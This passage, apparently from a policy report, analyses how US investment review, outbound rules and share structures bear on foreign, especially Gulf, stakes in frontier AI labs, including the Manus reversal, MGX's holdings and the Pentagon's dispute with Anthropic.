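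On December 29, 2025, Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion, about four times the earlier valuation. US outbound investment rules were unlikely to stop the purchase because they allow a buyer to buy out all of a company's Chinese owners if the company is no longer Chinese afterwards. Chinese authorities began investigating soon after the announcement. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law," according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

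In late April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the sale on national security grounds. By then Meta had owned Manus for four months. Meta had cut all operational and data links with Manus by June 12, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On August 11 Manus told users that it would become independent again and would delete data that some of them had created since the purchase. It attributed this to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

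The founders were back in control by September, but the company's ownership was still unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make the Chinese technology group Tencent its largest shareholder. The agent company had earlier left China and sold itself to an American buyer.

On paper, Beijing had little basis to intervene, since the seller was in Singapore, the buyer was in California and the sale had closed. Meta complied anyway. Published accounts do not explain why, but Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters, and people who built Manus may have family or property in China. A government can use such ties to restrain an AI company even if the company has moved its headquarters. But Beijing cannot take back what Meta's engineers learned during the months they had access to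 the technology, and a late American order has the same limit.

China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the reversal "rare." Beijing has since made such interventions easier. Its new outbound investment regulation provides for a broad national security review and makes individuals personally liable, according to Freshfields lawyers in Law360's *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk*. Chinese AI founders may soon be barred from selling their companies under Chinese rules, in addition to losing access to American investors under US rules.

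### What the rules can demand of an American lab

The outbound rules affect OpenAI and Anthropic only when the labs themselves invest abroad. Neither lab could buy part of a Chinese company that trains models above the 10^25 threshold, form a joint venture with one, or open a research center in Shanghai to develop such a model. The proposal would extend these limits to Chinese AI developers of every size.

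Whether the rules cover a deal can depend on the form of payment. If an American lab licensed a model to a Chinese company in exchange for shares, the lab would acquire an equity interest, and the rules could apply. A license for cash would not be an investment, so the government would have to rely on export controls to restrict it.

The rules do not let the US government decide who owns an American lab, who sits on its board or how it protects its model weights. The Treasury cannot use them to place a security officer in the company, as CFIUS can when a foreign investor buys a stake. The Treasury might obtain commitments from a lab that wanted a national interest exemption or was settling a violation, but a lab with no business in China would have no reason to do either.

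### Gulf funds with American investors

A fund organized in Abu Dhabi and run from there by non-Americans is not a US person, even if Americans supply some of its money. It can invest in a Chinese AI lab without telling the Treasury, but the duties apply to the Americans connected with it.

Suppose a California pension fund commits $50 million as a limited partner in a Gulf fund, knowing that the fund will probably invest in Chinese AI. If the Gulf fund then buys into a Chinese lab whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold, the pension fund has made a prohibited investment. The pension fund can avoid this by getting a binding promise that its own money will not go into such deals. The Gulf fund can then use other investors' money to buy the same stake. The current rule also exempts limited partners that commit no more than $2 million.

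American staff are a bigger constraint. A US citizen who helps run a Gulf fund may not direct an investment that would be illegal for an American, so the fund must keep that person out of the decision. The proposal would add a duty to report notifiable deals that the American directs. A subsidiary organized in the United States must comply as a US person, and so must foreign employees while they work in a New York office. If an American firm is the fund's general partner, it controls the fund and must try to prevent prohibited investments.

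None of these duties requires a Gulf government to sell its Chinese holdings or to choose between Chinese and American AI companies. When G42 promised to give up Chinese suppliers, the US had leverage because it controlled access to advanced chips. CFIUS could ask for a similar promise if a fund sought a covered stake in an American lab, but the outbound rules give the US no such opportunity.

The Treasury could also work through the fund's government. The 2024 rule lets it exempt some deals that involve other countries, and Rhodium Group expects Washington to seek matching investment controls in its trade agreements. If the United Arab Emirates adopted such controls, its officials could stop an Abu Dhabi fund from buying into a Chinese lab, even if no Americans were involved.

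## 2025 and 2026: a fast track for allied investors, and Gulf stakes in the leading labs

American law let Gulf funds invest in Chinese AI companies while they also bought stakes in American ones. The Trump administration tried to draw them away by offering easier CFIUS reviews to investors who could prove their distance from China.

### The America First Investment Policy

In the White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), a memorandum to his cabinet dated February 21, President Trump promised to ease restrictions on foreign investors in sensitive American businesses "in proportion to their verifiable distance and independence" from China and other adversaries. He promised a "fast-track" process for investors from certain allied and partner countries, on the condition that they avoid partnerships with adversaries. He also promised quicker environmental reviews for any investment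 above $1 billion, which could help a fund that pays for a data center.

The adversaries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela. Trump told agencies to use CFIUS and every other legal power to restrict China-affiliated investment in technology, critical infrastructure, health care, energy and other strategic sectors.

Another passage welcomes passive investment from "all foreign persons," describing passive stakes as those with no votes, board rights, managerial influence or access to unpublished technology. Read literally, the passage lets a Chinese fund own shares in a frontier lab, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction to restrict Chinese investors. The law supports the literal reading, since CFIUS has no authority over a stake that passive, whoever buys it.

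The memorandum changed no statute or regulation, so the legal tests for a Gulf fund seeking an observer seat at a lab stayed the same when Trump signed it. It also gives investors no rights they can enforce in court.

### The Known Investor Program

In May 2025 the Treasury announced the Known Investor Program, its version of the fast track. Trusted investors who file often would give CFIUS information about themselves before they had a deal to file, so that it would not have to gather everything again for each deal. Later that year the Treasury began a pilot in which a sample of its most frequent filers, from several countries, confidentially answered a long questionnaire.

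The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) set out the plan in February and invited comments until March 18. The program was still a pilot in September, when Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official responsible for investment security, said he expected it to start early in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

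Under the February proposal, an investor would have to meet these conditions before answering the questionnaire:

- It has filed at least three separate deals with CFIUS in the past three years and expects to file another within a year. CFIUS must have cleared at least one of the three, or replied that it could not reach a decision on the short form.
- CFIUS has not notified it in the past five years of a material misstatement or a material breach of a mitigation agreement.
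- It is not on any of six US sanctions and trade blacklists.
- It does not have its headquarters in an adversary country, and none of its directors or officers is a citizen of one or works mainly in one.
- No adversary government or blacklisted company owns more than 10 percent of it or can appoint a director. No other company or citizen from an adversary country owns more than 25 percent.
- No more than half its employees are in adversary countries. If it has factories or research sites, at least one of each is elsewhere.
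- As far as it knows, it does not use equipment from companies on three of the blacklists or build such equipment into its products.

Some of these conditions are stricter than they look. A Singapore fund would not qualify if one of its senior vice presidents were a Chinese citizen, even one who had lived in Singapore for twenty years. The equipment rule could be hard for Gulf investors to meet, because Huawei has sold a lot of telecommunications equipment in the region.

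Other conditions are loose because they apply to the investor and any affiliates it chooses to enroll, but not to companies in which it only holds shares. A fund could own 20 percent of a Chinese AI lab and still qualify to fill in the questionnaire. CFIUS would then learn of the holding, because the questionnaire covers investments in adversary countries, plans for the next two years and expected growth over the next five.

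The questionnaire also covers how often the investor has used its vetoes in American companies and how its directors pass information back to the fund. Those answers would be useful in a review of an AI lab, because an investor's record with other companies is better evidence of what it will do than a contract that sets out what it is allowed to do.

The eligibility conditions don't formally limit the program to named countries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). An Abu Dhabi fund could therefore apply, even though the United Arab Emirates is not one of the four excepted foreign states. The exemption for excepted investors is much more valuable than anything the program offers.

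A known investor would still have to make every mandatory filing, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes in *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), and CFIUS could still reject its deal. The law firm Sidley adds in *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal* (2026) that the Treasury has not promised shorter deadlines, narrower reviews or fewer questions. The Treasury asked the public which benefits it should offer.

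The program also offers little to an investor whose stakes in AI labs are all passive. Those purchases require no filing, so they don't count toward the three deals the investor needs to qualify, and qualifying wouldn't make them faster.

### The case for the program and the case against it

The Treasury defends the fast track on grounds of efficiency. Of the deals CFIUS reviewed over the past five years, it approved about 70 percent in the first stage and more than 90 percent overall. Much of the work in each review is learning who owns and runs the investor. If the investor has already explained this, officials can concentrate on the American company and the rights that come with the stake.

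CFIUS handled 207 notices and 140 declarations in 2025, which gives some idea of how much work a fast track could save. It cleared 92 of the declarations, asked for a full notice in 36 and could not reach a decision on 11, while one filer withdrew. It opened investigations into 114 of the notices, more than half. At most 53 percent of the filings could have been cleared in the first stage, so the committee's figure of 67 percent must be a share of deals rather than filings.

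| Investor's home | Notices in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33 | 26 | 33 | 92 |
| Japan | 15 | 24 | 23 | 62 |
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 21 | 18 | 61 |
| Singapore | 19 | 14 | 10 | 43 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Qatar | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

China's total is 87 excluding real estate cases. Refiled deals are counted more than once, which especially inflates China's figures. Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, but investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most separate deals.

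Emirati investors filed 61 notices, almost as many as Japanese investors, though the UAE's economy is far smaller. Of those notices, 42 concerned finance, information and services, the category that includes software companies. Emirati investors are the kind of repeat filer the program is meant for. Qatari investors might struggle to qualify because together they filed only five notices and two declarations in three years.

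Swift and Soh's comment to the Treasury called hidden ownership a bigger problem than slow reviews. They compare the fast-track program to the airport lanes that speed known travelers through security. Such a lane is harmless only if everyone else is still screened, but a foreign buyer behind an American shell company avoids screening. People form more than two million companies a year in the United States. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act to make such companies disclose their real owners, but the Treasury's financial crimes bureau has exempted more than 99 percent of them.

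They also want to disqualify investors from more countries, including those that help adversaries evade sanctions, and they mention intermediaries in Singapore and Turkey that handle sanctioned oil. If the Treasury applied this idea to whole countries, it could exclude Singapore's two state investors, GIC and Temasek, which are among the obvious candidates for an allied investor program.

*Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the think tank CSIS, gives an example of a risk that the ownership questions might catch. CFIUS once objected when a German drug company tried to buy another with US operations, because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm.

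Investors' lawyers have the opposite complaint. Freshfields says the pilot currently "resembles political theater" but could become a real improvement. The firm also proposes that CFIUS approve standard security measures for particular technologies in advance, so that parties could offer them at the start of a review. This may be a better idea than the pilot for AI labs, because a ready-made set of rules on model weights and engineers' visits would save time in every case, including an investor's first.

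Swift and Soh are right that a voluntary program won't expose anyone who hides, but the Treasury designed this one to speed up reviews for allied investors. It could help indirectly if officials used the time saved to look for unfiled deals. The Treasury has not published an estimate of that time or committed to using it that way.

### MGX

Abu Dhabi launched MGX in 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX. MGX holds stakes in three competing American AI companies.

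Abu Dhabi's MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion more than its target, and has invested money from it in 14 companies, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). It was the first time Abu Dhabi had relied on outside investors for such a fund, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026).

The outside money does not make MGX a private investor under CFIUS's government ownership test, which depends on who owns the fund's general partner. But the test would require a filing only if MGX acquired at least 25 percent of a lab's votes, and its known investments are far below that.

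MGX and its partners also own Aligned Data Centers, and MGX is planning a large computing site in France with Mistral and the French state bank Bpifrance. It has invested in Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications with their own data, and in Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind. An AI lab could get chips, buildings and cash all from MGX.

### Why Anthropic accepted Gulf money

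Anthropic reportedly refused Saudi money in 2024. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

Amodei admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with the best labs. He had wanted all the labs to refuse Gulf money, but once they failed to agree on that, he thought Anthropic would only hurt itself by refusing alone.

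He distinguished taking the money from building large data centers in the Gulf, which he still opposed because they would give authoritarian governments physical control of powerful hardware. Anthropic would accept only a narrow financial investment. He warned that even then, the hope of more money in later rounds could give the investors "soft power." He proposed to find out how much they would invest without further conditions and to refuse if they asked for any.

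This argument is weakest in its claim that Anthropic needed Gulf money. The company later raised $13 billion, $30 billion and $65 billion in three private rounds that included many American investors. It has not published how much came from the Gulf, so outsiders cannot tell whether it could have raised enough elsewhere. By November 2026 it probably could have, since Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the shares offered in its stock market listing. Amodei could not have known that in mid-2025, when the company was worth about a twenty-fifth as much.

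The memo also contains the best argument against its position. Each lab can justify taking the money because its rivals do, and could use the same reasoning to justify accepting an observer seat, or a data center in Abu Dhabi, if a competitor accepted one first.

### The stakes

Labs usually announce the size of a funding round and the names of the main investors, but not how much each invested. The table lists the main known investments by state-linked funds and includes SoftBank, a private investor, for comparison. QIA is the Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, and Humain is an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

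| Date | Lab and round | State-linked investors | Known size of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Anthropic, shares sold by FTX | ATIC (Mubadala) | $500 million, probably under 4 percent |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, $6.6 billion | MGX | Not disclosed |
| December 2024 | xAI, $6 billion | MGX, QIA, Oman Investment Authority | Not disclosed |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, $13 billion | QIA, GIC | Not disclosed |
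| January 2026 | xAI, $20 billion | MGX, QIA, Humain | Humain: $3 billion, about 1.3 percent |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, $30 billion | GIC, MGX, QIA, Temasek | Not disclosed |
| Spring 2026 | OpenAI, $122 billion | MGX | Not disclosed |
| 2026 | Anthropic, $65 billion | MGX, QIA | Not disclosed |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, stock market listing | MGX | Not disclosed |
| 2024 to 2026 | OpenAI, several rounds | SoftBank (private) | $64.6 billion, about 13 percent |

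None of the state-linked investors in the table is publicly known to have a board seat, observer seat or special voting right, or to have filed with CFIUS. Filings are confidential, so some investors may have filed without it becoming public.

QIA bought Anthropic shares in September 2025. Official statistics show that Qatari investors submitted one declaration and no notices to CFIUS that year. QIA may have submitted that declaration, or filed too late for the 2025 figures. Otherwise it bought the shares without telling CFIUS, which would have been lawful if the shares carried no special rights. QIA invested again in Anthropic's $65 billion round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

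MGX's share of Anthropic is easier to estimate. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that its holding had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the closing price of $97.17 on the first day of trading. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the listing price of $83, so it was worth roughly $1.76 trillion at the close. The gain alone equals about 1.1 percent of the company, and MGX's stake must be somewhat larger because its value also includes what MGX originally paid.

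MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round and OpenAI's $122 billion round. A lead investor often negotiates terms for the others and may ask for access to the company's accounts. According to Varghese, directors at MGX's October 2026 board meeting noted strong revenue growth at both labs. They may have seen private figures or relied on news reports. The source hardly matters under CFIUS's rules, because access to financial information does not turn a small stake into a covered investment.

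American antitrust law generally forbids one person to be a director of competing companies, and officials have applied the same rule to an investment firm that sends different people to each board. MGX owns shares in three rival AI companies, so it has a reason unrelated to national security to do without board seats.

Singapore's two funds attract much less attention than the Gulf's. GIC, which manages the country's reserves, was one of the two main leaders of Anthropic's $30 billion round. Its early investment in the company is now worth roughly 15 times what it paid, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. Temasek, which Singapore's finance ministry owns, joined the same round. Like the Gulf states, Singapore is a close security partner of the United States, trades heavily with China, and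 is not an excepted foreign state.

SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is far larger than any known state holding in a frontier lab. If SoftBank's voting share matches its equity share, it exceeds the 10 percent limit for a solely passive investment, and CFIUS could ask whether SoftBank's rights amount to control. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala supplied about $60 billion of SoftBank's first Vision Fund in 2017, but SoftBank invested in OpenAI through its second Vision Fund, which it finances largely itself.

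### From xAI to SpaceX

In February 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought his AI company xAI in exchange for shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's investors received about a fifth of the combined company. A 1 percent stake in xAI became about 0.2 percent of SpaceX. Humain, which had bought a $3 billion stake in xAI just before the merger, ended up with roughly 0.25 percent of SpaceX.

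The Gulf funds' percentage stakes shrank, but they now owned part of a much more sensitive business. SpaceX launches American military and intelligence satellites, and US export controls cover its rockets and much of its other technology. It clearly develops critical technologies, whereas the case for treating xAI alone as sensitive would have depended on the disputed status of model weights or on its users' data.

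The merger did not by itself require the funds to file with CFIUS if they received only ordinary shares, but giving them further rights would now have greater legal consequences. For example, if SpaceX gave Humain an observer seat, the parties would almost certainly have to file first, because SpaceX would need a license to export its rocket technology to Saudi Arabia.

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. MGX kept an investment in the company, and MGX's directors discussed that investment in October, along with SpaceX's growing revenue from leasing computing capacity.

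### Chinese investors and hidden holdings

Chinese funds do not appear among the announced investors in the three labs' large recent rounds. Official policy is one reason, but the labs also have commercial and political reasons to avoid Chinese shareholders. Some venture firms separated from their Chinese businesses before the policy existed. Notable Capital, which invested in Anthropic's $3.5 billion round of March 2025, was part of GGV Capital until GGV split from its Chinese operations in 2024.

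However, a list of announced investors does not show whose money is in each fund. In March 2025 the investigative news organization ProPublica, drawing on a Delaware lawsuit over a failed investment, described how Chinese investors had bought into SpaceX, which was then still private. In 2021 a Chinese company, Leo Group, had arranged to invest $50 million in SpaceX through an American fund manager. SpaceX's finance chief had the investment canceled after Leo announced it.

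The fund manager, Iqbaljit Kahlon, testified that SpaceX accepted Chinese money if it came through offshore vehicles in places such as the Cayman Islands. In October 2025 ProPublica published further testimony in which he said that some Chinese investors owned SpaceX shares directly.

ProPublica did not show that any of these investors had received secret technology, and a passive Chinese stake in a military contractor is not illegal in itself. The findings matter more as evidence about disclosure. If Kahlon was right, a company with highly sensitive government contracts was willing to accept Chinese money as long as it was kept secret, and the public learned of this only because two investors went to court. The holdings predate the February 2026 merger with xAI, which turned any that remained into stakes in a frontier lab.

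The risk from such a holding depends on the access and influence it gives the investor. A Chinese investor who owns 0.01 percent of SpaceX through three Cayman companies has a claim on profits and almost nothing else. The risk is greater if the intermediary fund receives technical briefings and passes them on, or if several hidden owners answer to the same government. CFIUS can demand the names of a fund's limited partners, but it first has to know that the fund needs scrutiny.

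### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company was worth $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). The public offering covered about 5 percent of the company, so nearly all the shares still belonged to employees, founders and investors who had bought in privately.

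CFIUS has the same legal authority over listed companies as over private ones. In 2018 it intervened in a hostile bid of about $117 billion for the Nasdaq-listed chipmaker Qualcomm. The bidder, Broadcom, a rival then based in Singapore, had also proposed its own candidates for Qualcomm's board. CFIUS ordered Qualcomm to postpone its shareholder meeting two days before the vote. The following week, President Trump prohibited the takeover and barred all of Broadcom's candidates from the board. A foreign shareholder that tried to elect directors at a listed AI lab could expect similar treatment.

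In practice, though, fewer new foreign stakes come under review. An investor in a private round can negotiate for an observer seat or technical briefings, but someone who buys the same number of shares through a broker can't, so a small purchase on the market is normally outside CFIUS's authority. MGX bought more Anthropic shares in the listing, and if it did so on the same terms as an ordinary market buyer, it would not have had to file with CFIUS.

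Existing investors usually lose some of their access as well when a start-up lists, because their contracts commonly end information rights and observer seats at that point. Securities rules also discourage a listed company from giving important information to favored shareholders before the public, unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential. A fund that wants to keep its privileges after the listing needs a new agreement, which CFIUS can review if it gives the fund a covered right.

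While Anthropic was private, it could turn away a Saudi fund for any reason, but it cannot choose who buys its shares on Nasdaq. Congress has not capped foreign ownership of AI companies, as it has in a few industries such as airlines, where foreigners may hold no more than a quarter of the votes.

A stock market listing makes large holdings easier to see. Anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it, and large investment managers must publish many of their American holdings every quarter, as Mubadala, Temasek and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund already do. But if a company worth $1.6 trillion has only one class of shares, 5 percent of it is $80 billion, more than MGX's entire first fund. Smaller investors can hold shares through brokers and offshore companies without appearing in any public record.

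CFIUS can still review private deals made before the listing. If a Gulf fund bought a covered stake in 2025 and never filed, CFIUS could review that purchase even though the fund's special rights ended at the listing. The buyers in the private share sale alongside Anthropic's public offering dealt directly with the company, so they could have negotiated rights that buyers on the stock exchange would not get.

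## What power a foreign stake gives each government

By late 2026 the Emirati fund MGX owned small stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. The US government might use such a stake to pressure a lab, because it can review some foreign investments, and the Emirati government might do so through the fund. Both governments have less leverage over a lab that can raise money elsewhere, because it can do without the investor.

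### Delay before a funding deadline

CFIUS can hurt a deal just by delaying it. A full case can take more than three months, and longer if the parties refile. CFIUS reports that the government's funding lapses in 2025 also delayed its acceptance of new filings, so some investors had to wait for their reviews to begin. A lab that has to pay for chips by a fixed date might accept weaker rights for its investor to shorten the wait.

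This works only when the lab needs the foreign investor's money, because a funding round can close without its slowest investor. According to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), MGX was negotiating in February to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. The round reached $30 billion. Even $1 billion from MGX would have been about 3 percent of that, and Anthropic could have collected the rest while CFIUS reviewed MGX.

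SoftBank, a Japanese company, supplied nearly a quarter of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round. The US government may therefore have more leverage over OpenAI through SoftBank than over Anthropic through an Emirati fund, although officials would find it harder to describe SoftBank as a threat.

Delay does less harm to a rich lab. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's listing documents, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the listing. Holding back one fund's contribution would hardly have affected a company with that much cash.

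### Conditions on clearance

CFIUS may impose conditions only for risks that arise from the transaction. Suppose the Defense Department wants a lab to drop its ban on autonomous weapons, and a Gulf fund is buying 1 percent of the lab with an observer seat. CFIUS could keep the observer out of technical briefings, because the seat creates a risk of leaks. It could not properly demand an end to the weapons ban, because the lab adopted the ban by itself and would keep it if the fund withdrew.

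The answer would change if the fund also got the right to approve the lab's military contracts. CFIUS could then argue that a foreign state might cut off an important supplier, and it could ask the lab to guarantee supply.

The national security limit is weaker in practice than on paper. No court can review the president's judgment of the risk, and the golden share in U.S. Steel included vetoes over matters with little connection to security. An executive order forbids agencies to trade leniency in a review for other favors, but reviews are confidential, so outsiders would struggle to detect such a trade.

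A lab's best protection is that it can refuse the investor. Suppose a fund offers $1 billion at a valuation of $380 billion (Anthropic's in February 2026), and the next bidder would pay 5 percent less per share. If the lab refuses the fund, it has to sell about 5 percent more shares to raise the same amount, which costs existing shareholders roughly $50 million. The lab might accept a security officer or an annual audit to save that much, but it would be unlikely to give up a policy it considers essential.

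### Old deals, fines and a golden share

CFIUS can still review a deal that nobody filed. Kirkland & Ellis says the CFIUS staff who look for such deals have more tools than ever, and expects AI infrastructure to be among the areas that draw disproportionate attention. The firm advises parties to record their reasons if they decide not to file.

For a lab, though, the threat is mild. CFIUS would first need authority over the old purchase, and a stake without special rights usually gives it none. If it did have authority and made MGX sell its Anthropic shares, MGX would bear any loss and Anthropic would keep the money MGX had paid. If CFIUS had already cleared the purchase, safe harbor would normally prevent it from making new demands.

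A mitigation agreement would give officials more lasting leverage, through inspections and fines for breach, but no frontier lab is publicly known to have signed one.

A golden share would give the president much more power than any of these measures. U.S. Steel accepted one because a foreign company was buying all of it. A fund that buys 1 percent of a lab has no veto over the lab's decisions, so it can't give one to the government. Only the lab could give the government a veto, and it would gain very little in return.

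### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to force Anthropic, a frontier AI lab, to change its policy, and the episode shows which powers the government chose to use. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. That vetting covers foreign ownership, so the agency presumably reviewed Anthropic's shareholders and found no obstacle. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

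That fall the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. CFIUS's powers come from another part of the same law.

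Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, one of which Congress passed in 2010 to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. The department's 2012 instructions described those adversaries as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements."

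#### In court

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, with opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended them in March. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

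Lin's decision did not end the blacklisting, because it covered only one of the two laws. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, as saying the designation still stood.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered it reasonable to fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

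On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

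#### The cost to the company

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked whether they could safely keep working with it. Its investors were worried too. Fortune (2026) interviewed six, who disagreed about the dispute. One, J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds, respected the company's positions but was disappointed that a national security matter had become public.

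The company kept both restrictions. Its position was worth billions of dollars to it, compared with the roughly $50 million at stake in the Gulf fund example. If a ban on all federal business could not change the policy, a threat to block a small foreign shareholder would have had almost no chance.

The government also needed something from Anthropic, and a government that wants a lab's best model has to be careful how much it damages the lab. On March 4, a day after the date on the designation, Michael wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and press reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

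### Why investment review played no visible part

Four state-linked funds joined Anthropic's $30 billion round in the same month as Hegseth's ultimatum, giving the government an opportunity to use investment review. But Hegseth did not threaten to use it, and it was not among the powers Anthropic challenged in court. As Lin summarizes it, the four-page memorandum justifying the designation cited Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press and the possibility that it would tamper with its models, but not its foreign shareholders.

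CFIUS might have opened a confidential case at the same time, and nobody outside would know. But there are good reasons to think it would have been the wrong tool:

- The restrictions on Claude came from Anthropic's own leaders, so the risk that worried the Pentagon did not arise from a foreign purchase.
- The funds apparently received no board seats or other special rights, which would leave CFIUS without authority.
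- A review takes months, and Hegseth wanted an answer in three days.
- Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company, which they could not do through a secret procedure.

CFIUS could at most have brought about a sale of the funds' shares, which would not have changed Anthropic's policy on weapons.

The government got faster compliance when it used export controls in June. Wheatley (2026) reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* that the order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models. Commerce did not have to show that any foreigner owned part of the company.

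Both episodes suggest that officials turn first to powers that apply to a lab regardless of who owns it, but both involve the same company and the same administration. CFIUS would have a much better opportunity to intervene if a lab depended on a single foreign investor with a board seat.

### OpenAI's idea of a public stake

In July 2026 OpenAI was considering giving the U.S. government 5 percent of the company, and it wanted other labs to give similar stakes. OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth about $43 billion at its spring valuation. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* describes the talks as very preliminary. The shares might go into a fund or into investment accounts for American households.

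CFIUS can give the government a say in how a company is run without giving it a share of the profits. OpenAI's idea would do roughly the reverse, because a 5 percent shareholder cannot outvote the others and an account that belongs to a household gives officials no power. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which kinds of public ownership spread the gains from AI and which strengthen oversight.

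A public stake might weaken oversight. In July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would lose money by delaying a profitable release. Some investors told Axios that the proposal looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favor with the administration. One critic warned that the government would harm competition by endorsing a single company.

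The plan would probably need an act of Congress. The government acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 under an existing law on subsidies for chip factories, which does not cover AI labs.

Anthropic has set aside a stake of a similar size for its own Public Benefit Fund, not for the government. It placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, in the fund (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Those shares have almost no votes, so the fund does not dilute the founders' control.

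### What a shareholder can do with its votes

Anthropic's share structure also limits what a foreign government can do with a stake. The seven founders jointly own a company whose Class F share narrowly outvotes all the Class A shares together. If MGX owned 2 percent of the Class A shares, it would have about 1 percent of the general vote.

MGX's votes would matter a little more if the founders fell out. When most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, that share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. But the founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares in total, roughly 9 percent of all Anthropic's stock, or about 240 million each. MGX's $20 billion gain corresponds to about 206 million shares at the price on the first day of trading, so it is about as large a shareholder as one founder.

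The Class F share disappears if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days. Class A holders would then control general votes, and a determined group of investors could win some of them. The investors still could not choose most of the directors, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the majority of the board through its own share, which has no expiration date. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust while they remain at the company if the employees vote with them.

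Four people ran the trust in October 2026, with a fifth seat empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
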